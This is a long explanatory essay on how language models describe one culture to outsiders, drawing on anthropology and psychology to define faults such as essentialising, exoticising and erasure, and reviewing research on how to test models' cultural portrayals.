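# How language models portray one culture to members of another

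## What explaining a culture to an outsider involves

People often ask language models how other people live. Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* that developers now build these models into search engines, online courses and travel planners, so the models increasingly shape what people learn about cultures around the world. The person asking is usually an outsider to the culture. Someone who belongs to it can often spot a lopsided answer at once, but an outsider usually cannot, and that answer may be most of what they know about the culture.

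Take an ordinary question: "What do people in India eat?" All three of these short answers are invented.

> "Indians are vegetarians by nature. Gentleness towards living things is in their blood, and you can taste it in every meal."

> "As dusk falls over lanes heavy with incense, women grind spices as their ancestors did a thousand years ago, and every meal becomes an offering."

> "Mostly curry, with rice or naan. Popular dishes include butter chicken and samosas."

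### What is wrong with the answers

The vegetarian answer essentialises Indians by presenting a trait as theirs by nature, as if all of them had it and always would. *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) describes essentialising as reducing identities to fixed characteristics, and identifies the harm as making differences between groups look inherent and insurmountable. The fault is easy to miss because the answer is also a compliment. Many Indians eat mutton, chicken or fish, and a reader who believed the compliment would have to conclude that they are somehow less Indian.

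The incense answer exoticises, meaning that its choice of details and wording makes a people seem strange, timeless or enchanting. People rarely describe an everyday American scene, such as lunch in Ohio, in this way. Nearly every detail in the answer may be true, since some women in India surely do grind spices at dusk, but the selection and wording are still at fault.

The curry answer flattens, meaning it reduces a varied culture to a narrow picture. It is not exotic, because its tone is plain and it makes no claim about anyone's nature. Butter chicken is a real dish, but the reader learns nothing about how diets differ with region, religion, caste and income, and would not guess that they do.

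An answer can also exoticize a culture without homogenizing it, for example by naming dozens of dishes from Kerala to Nagaland and presenting every one as exotic. But the two faults tend to occur together. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, cite the literary critic Edward Said's account of how Western writing built up an "Orient" out of stock themes, including exoticism and homogeneity.

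Urman and colleagues treat flattening as necessary but not sufficient for stereotyping. A stereotype must be narrow, and it must also consist of descriptions that people already recognise as the standard ones for that group. The curry answer meets both conditions. An answer that mentioned only rice and lentils would be just as narrow, but few outsiders would recognise it as a cliché about India. Their study dealt with image generators, but its test for flatness also suits text. They looked for a small vocabulary that recurred for one country whether the request concerned housing, policing or holidays. A single short reply is almost bound to be narrow, so it takes several replies to show that a model's portrayal is consistently narrow.

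Erasure is the harm that results when a culture goes missing in this way. Qadri and colleagues take the idea from media studies and divide it into omission, where a culture does not appear at all, and simplification, where it appears in only one dimension. An obvious objection is that every answer leaves out nearly everything, so every answer would count as erasure.

In *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) offer a definition that deals with the objection. They define erasure as a de-emphasis of some target, and anyone who alleges it has to say what the answer is being compared with. Suppose a critic complains that the curry answer erases the food of India's north-eastern states. That food is the target, and the answer is the object of analysis. The critic must then state what knowledge the answer ought to reflect (a general-purpose assistant should draw on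 more than restaurant menus abroad). The critic must also describe a better alternative, such as an answer of equal length that mentions the north-east, and name the background pattern that the alternative would repeat less, here a habit of leaving those states out of accounts of India. Without the alternative and the pattern, the critic has found a gap but has not yet shown a harm. The definition does not settle which patterns matter. Liu and colleagues say that this is a normative judgment, and two honest critics may make it differently.

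### How a model comes to answer

Most developers keep their training data private, but the Allen Institute for AI published everything behind its Olmo 3 models, which makes them a convenient example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across some 5.9 trillion tokens of text, much of it from the web. A shorter stage then strengthens mathematics, code and general knowledge. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. The model imitates example answers, learns from pairs of answers in which one is labelled better, and finally receives rewards for good replies. In many systems people choose the better answer of each pair, so the model learns their taste. Post-training uses about 45 billion tokens for the Olmo 3 family, according to *Operationalising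 the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), which is less than a hundredth of the pretraining text.

Wang and colleagues identify two problems with how language models learn to describe groups of people. Web text seldom identifies its author, so an outsider may well have written a passage that names a group. Training also rewards the likelier continuation, which works against describing less common ways of being a member of that group. They tested this argument by asking four models from 2023 to answer as members of various American groups. For some groups, notably people with impaired vision, the replies resembled outsiders' imitations more than insiders' own accounts. For others, the effect was weak or absent. They did not test national cultures, so applying their conclusions to a question like "What do people in India eat?" relies more on the argument than on the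 data.

*Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) argues that projects that mine the internet for facts about cultures mainly collect the stereotypes held by whoever was writing. Its example is that Midwestern Americans say "pop" for a fizzy drink. Discussion of Midwesterners records that they are known for saying it, which is a different fact from their saying it. Similarly, travellers post about street snacks, while hardly anyone posts about reheating yesterday's rice. As a claim about language models this would be too strong, because pretraining text also includes recipes, menus and complaints that insiders wrote for each other. Still, an outsider's question is much more like text that explains a culture than like text insiders write for each other, so it may well prompt the kind of answer found in explanatory text.

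The reader of a guidebook can look up who wrote it, when, and for whom. When a friend from Chennai talks about her grandmother's cooking, you know her background and can take it into account. A model's answer is written in one voice and has no named author. Zhou and colleagues discuss a machine-written podcast script in which a host mentions films "your grandma might watch". Between people, this remark builds rapport by drawing on shared experience, but the model has no grandmother and no such experience to draw on.

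The answer also leaves its cultural standpoint unstated, though it may well have one. *InsideOut* (2025) cites earlier findings that models tend to fall back on a Western standpoint when they write about culture. Urman and colleagues found something similar in image systems, which rewrite a user's request before drawing anything. Of all the countries tested, the United States was the one whose rewrites were closest to those for a request that named no country.

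It is less certain whether different models also have the *same* voice. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026), 15 models wrote 750 metaphors for time, and 80.5% of the metaphors likened it to a river. However, the test had no matched group of people for comparison, time was among the least varied of the twelve topics tried, and changing the prompt reliably produced more variety. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence does not establish a "hivemind", and they leave open whether one exists.

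### How researchers test answers

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, scored the same way each time so that different models can be compared. Much of the appeal of multiple-choice benchmarks is that they are easy to score. They can show that a model fails but not where in training the failure arose, a point *Position* (2026) makes about cultural erasure.

Free-form descriptions have no answer key, so someone has to read them, and there are often too many for people to read. Researchers therefore use model judges, which are language models that receive a question, an answer and written instructions, and return a label or a score. For *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) collected about 1.1 million answers to questions from Reddit and had model judges attach some 16 million labels to them.

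A model used as a judge needs checking before anyone relies on it. Pawar and colleagues had two people check a sample of 150 answers for each kind of label. The checkers almost always agreed when the judge had marked an answer as free of generalisations about a group, but each agreed only 71% of the time when it had marked an answer as generalising. A count of generalising answers from that judge would therefore include a fair number of false positives. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, object more broadly to using models as judges of culture without outside validation. Their objection is reasonable, since a judge trained on the same web text as the model it grades may miss the same things.

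### Why a country stands in for a culture

Before testing a model, researchers must say whose culture they mean, but they tend to avoid this. In *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) read more than 90 papers on culture and language models and found that none explicitly defined culture. Most used a region, a language or both as a stand-in. Little had changed by 2026. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026), which draws on what people in nine countries said matters most in their own cultures, groups those people by country and calls this the norm in the field.

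Country labels are practical because surveys, statistics and participant recruitment are all organized by country, and the labels mean roughly the same thing everywhere. Qadri and colleagues note that places record ethnicity differently or not at all, which is partly why they used cities instead.

Treating each country as a single culture hides the differences within it and much of what crosses its borders. Luxembourg has three official languages, and *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) notes that the law there uses only French, while the choice of language elsewhere depends on the situation and the listener. No single language represents that country's culture. AlKhamissi and colleagues found even broader categories: one benchmark put Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label, and another treated Arabic as equivalent to "Middle Eastern culture".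 Caste gets little attention, though it matters a good deal to who eats what in India. Adilazuarda and colleagues attribute this to the field taking its social categories from Western debates about diversity. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a review of 105 cultural benchmarks that found 97.1% of them focused on majorities.

The country can still be a useful label. The outsider asked about India, so an answer has to start there. Bagheri Nezhad (2026), in *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, suggests treating such stand-ins for culture as "partial windows", which seems right. An answer or a test goes wrong when it treats one partial view as the whole culture.

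### Knowledge, values and fair description

Research on culture and language models mixes together three questions that have different answers.

One question is whether a model reliably gives correct answers about the facts of a culture. A quiz on festival dishes, for example, tests this.

Another question is whether the model shares the culture's values. Researchers usually test this by asking a model questions from the World Values Survey, a large international opinion poll, and comparing its answers with those of real respondents. One question is whether it is ever justifiable to claim government benefits you are not entitled to. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that the models' answers for all countries clustered near the middle of the scale, far from the survey results. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) says that scoring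 models against surveys "goes astray" as a test of cultural alignment.

The remaining question, and the subject here, is whether the model describes the culture fairly to other people. Having the facts or sharing the culture's values doesn't guarantee that it will. A model could pass every quiz about Indian food and still produce the incense answer. It could share Indian values and still essentialise Indians, or have very different values and write a fair account, as a good foreign correspondent does. Facts and values do affect the description, since a model cannot report facts it lacks and its values can influence its wording. In "many Indians eat with their hands even today", for example, "even today" implies a judgement. But the field has mostly studied facts and values, not description. AlKhamissi and colleagues sorted 20 benchmarks by the idea of culture behind them and found that most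 of the prominent ones treat culture as a set of facts or a set of attitudes that surveys can measure.

Judging a description of a culture starts with deciding what a good one looks like. Anthropology and psychology have both worked on this. Anthropology contributes the idea of "thick" description, which covers both what people do and what it means to them. The next step is to choose questions to put to a model. Its answers then need checking for parts of the culture they leave out, sweeping statements, exotic wording and disclaimers that change nothing, and for whether they speak from inside or outside the culture and preserve disagreements among insiders. Members of the culture should read the same answers, and their judgments may not match the counts from these checks. The remaining steps are to look for causes, try fixes, work out what a good reply to the question about Indian food would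 contain and how to score it, and ask how much of this the evidence supports.

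## Choosing a standard from anthropology and psychology

Most of an anthropologist's job is describing other peoples to outsiders, and from the 1970s a growing number of anthropologists and literary critics argued that this work itself did harm. Much of the vocabulary for judging how a language model portrays a culture comes from that argument. The replies to these critics matter as much as their objections, because a model built to satisfy every objection could tell outsiders almost nothing.

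### Objections to describing other peoples

Edward Said's *Orientalism* (1978) is about two centuries of European and American writing on the Middle East. Said was less interested in the errors in that writing than in how it gained authority. Scholars cited earlier scholars, and travellers who had read them went to Egypt and reported what they had read. Said compares this to a reader who learns from a book that lions are fierce and then meets a fierce one. The reader now trusts the author and wants more, so the next books explain how to handle a fierce lion and later ones explain where the fierceness comes from, which narrows the subject to one trait. The people described in the books rarely get to answer. Said's example is Kuchuk Hanem, an Egyptian courtesan whom the novelist Gustave Flaubert met on his travels. Flaubert told his readers what was typically Oriental about her without including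 her own account.

Historians such as Robert Irwin have faulted Said for passing over German scholars, who led the field for much of the nineteenth century and had no empire in the region to serve. This criticism weakens his link between scholarship and conquest but barely affects his point that books about a place give rise to more books like them. That point applies to language models because they learn about a culture from texts, without encountering the culture itself.

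In *Time and the Other* (1983), the anthropologist Johannes Fabian observed that anthropologists talk with people in a shared present during fieldwork, but then write about them as if they lived in an earlier age. He calls this the denial of coevalness ("coeval" means "of the same time"). Words such as "primitive" and "tribal" do this openly, as does the incense answer, in which women grind spices as their ancestors did. The "ethnographic present" does it less obviously. If an anthropologist saw people hunting at dawn in 1931, a textbook from 1970 may still say that they hunt at dawn. The present tense is harmless in a sentence like "Germans sort their rubbish". The problem arises when a text covers the history of one people but only the customs of another.

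Abu-Lughod (2012), in *Escribir contra la cultura*, the Spanish edition of her 1991 essay "Writing Against Culture", extended the criticism to the word "culture" itself. She grants that it began as an improvement on "race", because people learn a culture and can change it. But she argues that in practice it came to make differences seem almost as fixed as race had. Twentieth-century Orientalists replaced race with religion and language in their explanations of a country's economy, government and character, but they kept the same division between East and West.

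Abu-Lughod also objects to generalising itself, because it implies that the writer stands apart from what he describes, which nobody does. A French anthropologist in Algeria during its war of independence was part of the situation he wrote about, whether or not he mentioned it. Generalising also leaves out disagreement and doubt. An anthropologist hears people argue, hesitate and change their minds, then writes that "the Bedouin" believe something, which makes them look unchanging and sealed off from everyone else. In the Egyptian Bedouin community where she worked, the same people spoke of honour and modesty in one setting and recited poems of vulnerability and attachment in another. "Bedouin value honour" is true, but a reader who had only that sentence would have no reason to expect the poems.

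Abu-Lughod proposes that anthropologists study what people do and say in particular situations, without assuming that it all fits together. She also wants them to trace the connections between the place they study and the place they come from. Her best-known remedy is to write "ethnographies of the particular". Anthropologists routinely write sentences like "The Bongo-Bongo are polygamous" (a stock joke name for any remote tribe). She would rather ask how one man and his three wives, in a community she had known for ten years, live with the arrangement: what they remember, what they disagree about and how they justify it. She hopes that such accounts will complement other kinds of anthropology rather than replace them.

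A language model cannot easily follow this advice because it has no first-hand knowledge of the household, and if it invents one, it presents fiction as testimony. It can instead cite someone who has published an account of their own life, such as a cookery writer from Kerala, and make clear that this is one person's account.

### How wording makes a custom strange

Decades earlier, an American anthropologist had shown how much of a people's strangeness can come from the writer. *Body Ritual among the Nacirema* (Miner, 1956) describes Americans, whose name it spells backwards, as a people who think the human body ugly and spend much of the day on rites to hold off its decay. The bathroom in each house is a shrine with a chest of charms and a small font of holy water. Brushing teeth is a daily rite of pushing a bundle of hog hairs and some magical powder around the mouth. The dentist is a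 "holy-mouth-man" who enlarges the holes in people's teeth, and they go back once or twice a year although their teeth keep decaying. Women who use hair dryers are said to bake their heads in small ovens four times in each lunar month.

Miner makes Americans seem foreign mostly through vocabulary. He writes "shrine" for bathroom and "natives" for people. He also withholds the reasons that an American would give for a practice, or reports them as superstition, and he attributes each practice to everyone. He closes with a passage in which the anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski looks down on magic from "developed civilization", which is the time-shift that Fabian would later attack. Some of the effect comes from exaggeration rather than wording, as when Miner has dentists gouge large sections out of healthy teeth.

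Miner's article suggests a simple check, which is to try the same wording on the asker's own country. "As dusk falls over Ohio, fathers tend the ancestral grill" is obviously silly, and a sentence about India written the same way has the same fault. The check only tests wording, so a plainly worded list of nothing but festivals and fire-walking would pass despite its narrow selection. Some customs also really are rituals, so a writer who describes a Hindu ceremony at a household shrine should not avoid the words "ritual" and "shrine" because Miner made fun of them.

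### The wink and the twitch

Miner's account describes behaviour in detail but explains none of it, because it leaves out what the toothbrusher thinks he is doing. *The Interpretation of Cultures* (Geertz, 1973) argues that anthropology's task is to supply this missing part, and borrows an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys rapidly close and open their right eyes. One has a twitch. The other is winking, which means he is deliberately sending a particular person a message in a code they share, without the others noticing. A camera would record the same movement in both. A third boy makes fun of the wink by copying it badly, after practising at home in front of a mirror. His eyelid also moves the same way both times, but at the mirror he is rehearsing and in front of the others he is mocking. "He contracted his right eyelid" is a thin description that fits all four cases, while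 a thick description tells the reader which one took place.

Geertz adds a story he heard in Morocco in 1968 about events in 1912. Robbers from a rebel Berber tribe attacked a Jewish trader named Cohen and killed two of his guests. Under the old rules of trade, the tribe owed him several times the value of his goods. With an allied sheikh and some armed men, Cohen went into rebel territory and seized the tribe's sheep. Its horsemen caught up, saw who the raiders were, negotiated, and let him pick out 500 sheep as damages. French officers, whose army had just taken over the area, did not believe his story, jailed him as a spy and took the sheep. A thin description would record only that a man drove sheep down a road, and would leave out that the Berbers thought he was collecting a debt while the French thought he was in league with the enemy.

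A thick description includes people's reasons for what they do. It can be short, and it doesn't need atmosphere. "Many Hindu families keep shoes out of the kitchen because they think of it as a pure place" is thick because it explains the practice as the families see it. The incense answer is atmospheric but isn't thick, because it doesn't give anyone's reasons.

Adilazuarda and colleagues apply the distinction between thin and thick description to research on language models. They treat thin description as the outsider's view and thick description as one that adds the insiders' own explanations. Geertz separates the two views less neatly. He holds that an anthropologist's data are already interpretations of other people's interpretations, so even a thick account remains the writer's. Abu-Lughod more sharply criticises the school of anthropology that followed this approach for replacing generalisations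 about behaviour with generalisations about meanings. The statement "To Indians, food is sacred" is about meaning, but it is as sweeping as the claim that all Indians are vegetarians.

### When the reader has only one story

In *The Danger of a Single Story*, the transcript of a 2009 talk, the novelist Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie (2020) describes how one-sided stories about a group affect the people who hear them. She recalls a boy named Fide who worked in her parents' house in Nigeria. All she had heard of his family was that they were poor. When she visited them and saw a patterned basket that his brother had woven, she was startled that anyone in the family could make something. Later, other people made similar assumptions about her. Her American roommate assumed that she could not use a stove and asked to hear her "tribal music", and Adichie offered her Mariah Carey. A professor told her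 that her novel was not authentically African because its characters drove cars and were not starving.

In her best-known sentence, she faults stereotypes for being "incomplete", not for being false. This fits the case of Fide, whose family really was poor, but some of her other examples were false. The roommate was wrong about the stove, and a London merchant who sailed to West Africa in 1561 wrote of people without heads. Portrayals therefore need to be checked for truth as well as completeness.

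One of Adichie's anecdotes also challenges Abu-Lughod's remedy. A student told her it was a shame that Nigerian men were physical abusers, like the father in her novel. She replied that she had just read *American Psycho*, and that it was a shame that young Americans were serial murderers. The student had generalised from a novel, even though novels are about as particular as writing gets. Adichie says she never generalised about Americans this way because America's cultural and economic power had given her many other stories about it, not because she had better judgement. An outsider who asks a model about a little-known people is in the student's position. They may take a vivid story about one Bedouin family as typical of all Bedouin, unless the answer makes plain that other families live differently.

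### Replies to the objections

Christoph Brumann, a German anthropologist, has defended the concept of culture since the 1990s. *Culture*, his encyclopedia entry (Brumann 2026), reviews the dispute. He and others replied that the critics were attacking a crude form of the idea that classical anthropology had never used. They also pointed out that most Japanese greet each other differently from most Italians, and that banning the word "culture" would leave this fact without a name. In the Max Planck Institute for Social Anthropology's *The Anthropological Concept of Culture*, he adds that it would be unwise to drop the concept just as the public begins to use it in the anthropologists' sense. By his account, the sceptics have largely won and anthropologists now use the word much less, but they still study what people share, under other names.

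Brumann proposes thinking of culture as a toolbox. It offers people tried responses to problems, usually more than one for each problem, and most people now have tools from several cultures. When he studied Kyoto, its architects used the same design software as architects elsewhere, and its urban planners knew more about German planning law than he did.

He also describes cultural consensus analysis, a way to measure sharing. Researchers ask many members of a group the same questions and measure how closely each pair agrees. If one underlying set of answers accounts for most of the agreement, the group has a consensus on that topic, and the method shows how strong it is and whose answers are closest to it. It can also detect subgroups that disagree systematically. Anthropologists have used it to study topics as different as how people sort fish and what they value in the environment. The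 method largely answers the complaint that claims about a culture must treat everyone as alike, because such a claim can also describe disagreement, such as a split by age on a particular question.

Brumann concedes a good deal to his opponents by asking anthropologists to "research against culture", which means testing other, more specific explanations of what people do before settling on culture. A family that eats little meat may be following its religion, or meat may cost too much. Abu-Lughod, on the other side of the debate, gives a similar warning in *Do Muslim Women Really Need Saving?* about the American intervention in Afghanistan, where the image of "the Muslim woman" hid a messy political history.

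Another reply is political. In a 1985 essay on historians of India's poor, the literary theorist Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak allowed for a "strategic" use of essentialism, in which a group may speak as if it had one shared nature so long as the political purpose is clearly visible. Brumann explains why groups do this. For Indigenous peoples, "having" a culture, preferably one that looks authentic, can be a resource, and a culture's own members often package it selectively for outsiders.

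Abu-Lughod accepts that essentialist claims can help build unity for a while. But she objects that Gandhi's appeal to a spiritual India against a materialist West keeps the Orientalists' division and only reverses its values. It also ignores differences among Indians and how their lives have changed. Spivak later gave up the phrase "strategic essentialism" because people kept the essentialism but forgot that it was meant to be strategic. The strategic justification also applies only to people with a stake in the struggle. A model can report that a movement presents its people as spiritual, and explain why. If it repeats the claim as a fact about Indians, readers can't see the claim's political purpose.

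### Accuracy and the traveller's needs

Some psychologists think the critics are too quick to assume that general beliefs about groups are false. Lee Jussim, who has reviewed the research, considers the accuracy of stereotypes one of the larger and better replicated findings in social psychology. In these studies, people estimate, for example, how ethnic groups in their country differ in schooling, or how men and women differ in some trait. Researchers then compare the estimates with measured differences, and often find a fairly good match.

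Beliefs about national character are much less accurate. *National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures* (Terracciano et al., 2005) compared 3,989 people's descriptions of the typical member of a culture with personality assessments of actual members. People within a culture largely agreed on what they were like, but their descriptions did not match the assessments. The comparison is open to some doubt, since people may rate themselves against their neighbours rather than against the world. Even so, it suggests that agreement among insiders does not make a claim about temperament true. A model can describe habits that someone has counted more reliably than it can describe what Italians or Indians are "like". Even an accurate average does not show why a difference exists or what any one person will do.

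A simpler objection to the critics is that travellers need practical guidance. Someone about to have dinner with a family in Chennai wants to know whether to take off her shoes and whether to bring wine. Telling her that every household is different is true but doesn't help her decide. A 2010 blog post, *(How) Can one conduct research "against culture"?*, accepts Abu-Lughod's criticism but compares the problem to learning a language. Students need the standard form to get started, and teachers keep teaching its grammar even though students later arrive in the country and find that nobody quite speaks it.

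The traveller needs a generalisation with clear limits. In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey, about four in ten Indian adults called themselves vegetarian and about eight in ten limited meat in some way. That summary is also short, but it is more useful to a host planning a menu than "Indians are vegetarians", and it doesn't imply that an Indian who eats mutton is less Indian.

### How people hear general statements

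"Indians are vegetarians" is a generic statement, a sentence about a group that doesn't say how many of its members it applies to. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie has shown that people's acceptance of such sentences depends only loosely on numbers. People accept "ticks carry Lyme disease", although few ticks do, and "ducks lay eggs", although only grown females lay them. Yet they reject "books are paperbacks", although many are. Leslie argues that generic statements express the mind's default way of generalising, which does not involve counting. When a trait is striking, and above all when it is dangerous, a few cases are enough. This is sensible when thinking about ticks, but when applied to people it lets a handful of violent acts support a generalisation about a whole religion.

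Listeners infer more from a generic statement than the speaker had evidence for. Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman tested this with invented animals in *Generic Statements Require Little Evidence for Acceptance but Have Powerful Implications* (2010). People who were told what share of the animals had a trait often accepted the generic statement even when the share was modest. Other people, who heard only the generic statement, guessed that nearly all the animals had the trait. Someone who grew up in India can correct for this gap when reading a generic statement about Indians, because they have experience that an outsider lacks.

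Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek studied the question for groups of people in *Cultural Transmission of Social Essentialism* (2012). They invented a people called Zarpies and drew them with varied skin colours, ages and sexes so that nothing visible marked them as a kind. Four-year-olds heard a picture book about Zarpies, with either generic text, such as "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs", or text about a single character, such as "this Zarpie is scared of ladybugs". Both versions had the same pictures and traits. The researchers then tested how far the children essentialised Zarpies, for instance whether they expected a Zarpie's child to have Zarpie traits even if someone else raised the child. Children who had heard the generic text essentialised more, and in two studies the effect appeared in both four-year-olds and adults.

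To test the reverse effect, researchers in a further study led some parents to believe that Zarpies were a distinct kind of people, and then had parents talk through a picture book with their children. The parents who held this belief used more generic statements than those who didn't. A belief in essences can therefore pass from parent to child through ordinary sentences, without anyone stating it.

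Later work found that generic statements do not always lead listeners to essentialise. In *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, Noyes and Keil (2020) gave 240 American children aged four to nine generic statements about an invented group, describing biological traits to some children and cultural traits to others. All the children thought the traits were no accident. The four- and five-year-olds attributed them to upbringing, while the older children inferred an essence or an upbringing depending on the type of trait. So a generic statement implies that the pattern has some reason, and listeners infer that reason from whatever other information they have.

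Research linking essentialising to prejudice is also mixed, according to *When the Minority Thinks “Essentially” Like the Majority*. The paper distinguishes the belief that a group's bodily features are inherited from the belief that its behaviour is inherited. In its study of how Black people think about white people, only the belief about behaviour predicted prejudice.

These experiments used invented groups so that participants would have no prior beliefs about them. Adults who ask about India already have some, so the size of the effect may differ for them. The practical lesson still holds reasonably well. A generic statement in a model's answer is a reason to look closer, but the explanation beside it matters more than the grammar. "Tamils eat rice because the river deltas grow it" is the same kind of sentence as "gentleness is in their blood", but it attributes the trait to farming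 rather than to inborn nature.

### A proposal for AI evaluation

In *Against 'softmaxing' culture*, Mwesigwa (2025) applies several of these objections to the testing of AI systems. Softmax is the function that turns a language model's raw scores for possible next words into probabilities. Mwesigwa uses it as a metaphor because he thinks models favour a culture's frequent expressions and suppress its rare ones, so that what is probable is mistaken for what is appropriate. The metaphor is slightly inaccurate, since a model that sampled faithfully from its probabilities would still occasionally produce rare expressions. But the worry remains, because a person who asks only once will usually see a common one.

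Mwesigwa mainly criticizes how researchers define culture before they test for it. Many rely on Geert Hofstede, a social psychologist who defined culture as a "collective programming of the mind" and described countries by six dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. Mwesigwa thinks that fixing the definition of culture in this way invites the stereotyping that the tests should catch. He would have evaluators ask "when is culture?" instead of "what is culture?", meaning in which situations, and in relation to whom, a practice or value counts.

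Mwesigwa also wants evaluators to relate what is particular to what is universal. He follows the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu, who argued that people of different cultures could not communicate without something in common, including the capacity to reason from examples and some concern for others. Relating the two helps prevent exoticising. A reader in Ohio who knows nothing about weddings in Tamil Nadu still knows what it is like to feed a large group of relatives, and an account that starts there makes the differences easier to understand.

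This position paper suggests a direction but offers no data or worked-out test. Changing the question does help on a small scale. Many Hindus who eat meat give it up on certain weekdays or during certain festivals, so "When do they not eat meat?" can be answered better than "Are Indians vegetarian?"

### Tests for an answer

The objections and replies together support a handful of tests that a reader can put to any description of a people:

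1. Claims about the group carry a quantity, a place or a condition wherever the writer could know one, and claims about temperament need better evidence than claims about habits.
2. A member of the group who does otherwise could read the answer and still count as a member.
3. The people live in the same present as the reader, and old customs come with dates or signs of change.
4. Customs come with the reasons that insiders give for them, and where insiders give different reasons the answer does not pick one for everybody.
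5. The wording would not sound absurd in a description of the reader's own country.
6. Neither "nature" nor "culture" serves as the explanation where price, law, climate or history would do better.
7. The outsider can still act on the answer, for example by knowing whether to take off her shoes.

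## Choosing the questions to put to a model

An evaluator applies these tests to a model's answers, which depend on how she asks. She can ask about a culture directly or set a task that happens to involve it. She also has to decide whether to name the country, which language to write in, what to say about the asker, whether to ask follow-up questions, and how many answers to collect.

### Asking outright or in passing

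"Who does the cooking in India?" is a direct request. Writing a script for a short film about an Indian cook is an incidental task, because the model has to make the cook a man or a woman without being asked about gender.

Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, compared the two approaches. They asked 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks. They put the same question to eight models and also had them write scripts and other media about a person of unstated gender doing each task. When asked directly, the models gave answers close to those of local respondents, with an average correlation of 0.81 for the five general-purpose models. The male share across all roles was 44% in the direct answers and 66% in the scripts, and for cooks it was 16% and 79%.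 The percentages for direct answers are approximate because the researchers converted them from a five-point scale. Switching from question to script changed the average score about twice as much as switching between the two most different models.

This study was about gender, but the same could easily happen with other parts of a portrayal. A model may portray a culture less carefully when the culture is only the setting than when the question is directly about it, so a test should include both kinds of request. Incidental tasks take more answers to score, because only the share of male cooks across many scripts is evidence. Questions people have posted on Reddit are a useful source of direct requests. The model should also have to explain in its own words, because picking the right option from a list is easier.

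### Naming the country

Pumpkins are mostly green in Japan, but when Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered orange. When the question mentioned Japan, it answered green. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, they call this difference the "explicit–implicit localization gap". The model has the local knowledge but often doesn't use it unless the prompt names the place.

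Researchers wrote or collected nearly 12,000 questions about names, cities, food and customs in Bangladesh, France, Russia, Turkey and the United States. Each question offered two answers, usually one American and one local. The researchers varied the language of the question and whether it began with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". They defined the gap as a model's accuracy in English with that sentence minus its accuracy in the local language without it. Across seven models, the gap was usually above 10 percentage points, and it reached 68 points in Bengali for Aya 8B, a model designed to be multilingual. Larger models had smaller gaps. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 had a gap of 22 points, compared with 35 for the 9-billion version.

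Some of this gap may be reasonable caution. To answer some of the questions, the model had to guess the asker's name or city, and a person who writes in Russian may well live in Kazakhstan. GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the city questions when it had no context.

Naming the country also made the answers more alike and, according to a model judge, more stereotyped. The researchers gave the models 24 writing tasks, such as a recipe for a local dish or a story about a boy and his kite, and collected 30 answers to each. They measured similarity using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Naming the country raised the average similarity from 0.337 to 0.368 for the smaller Gemma 2 model, but only from 0.317 to 0.324 for GPT-4o, which is little more than the measurement error. On the Turkish prompts, Gemma's stereotype score rose from 0.003 to 0.222.

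The same judge rated the answers with the country sentence as more faithful to the culture in all five languages. Stereotyping and faithfulness can rise together because a story about a kite that is set nowhere in particular can't stereotype Turks or tell anyone about Turkey. So part of the increase in stereotyping comes from the model portraying a country at all. The study does not show how large that part is.

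Veselovsky and colleagues also tried to bring in the country without mentioning it. They recorded the model's internal activity on prompts with and without the country sentence, averaged the difference into a "steering vector", and added this vector at one layer while the model wrote. For questions about Turkey, the share of local answers rose from 56% to 70%, compared with 91% when the prompt included the country sentence. Steering produced more varied writing than the sentence did, and the judge found it less stereotyped in every language except French. But steering could also bring in traditions from the wrong culture. When asked for a traditional dance, the model steered towards Turkey described the dabke, which comes from the Levant, and the model steered towards Bangladesh described Bharatanatyam, which comes from Tamil Nadu. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which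 chatbot users don't have.

A simpler method, putting one local word such as "baklava" or "Istanbul" at the start of the prompt, closed much of the gap in accuracy, although the researchers did not check its effect on stereotyping. An outsider who asks about India will usually name India, so most test prompts should name the country. A few could mention only Chennai or dosas, to see whether the model answers differently when it has to infer the country.

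### The language of the prompt

Most outsiders ask in their own language, which can affect whom and what they hear about. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models in 12 languages who was responsible for 21 disputed inventions and discoveries, and collected about 76,000 answers. When asked about radio, the models mentioned the Russian physicist Alexander Popov 85% of the time in Russian and about half the time in other languages. They mentioned the Chinese printer Bi Sheng 19 percentage points more often when the question was in Chinese. Alexander Graham Bell and Isaac Newton appeared in nearly every answer in every language. Answers in a claimant's own language were slightly shorter than the others, so the effect did not come from longer lists of names.

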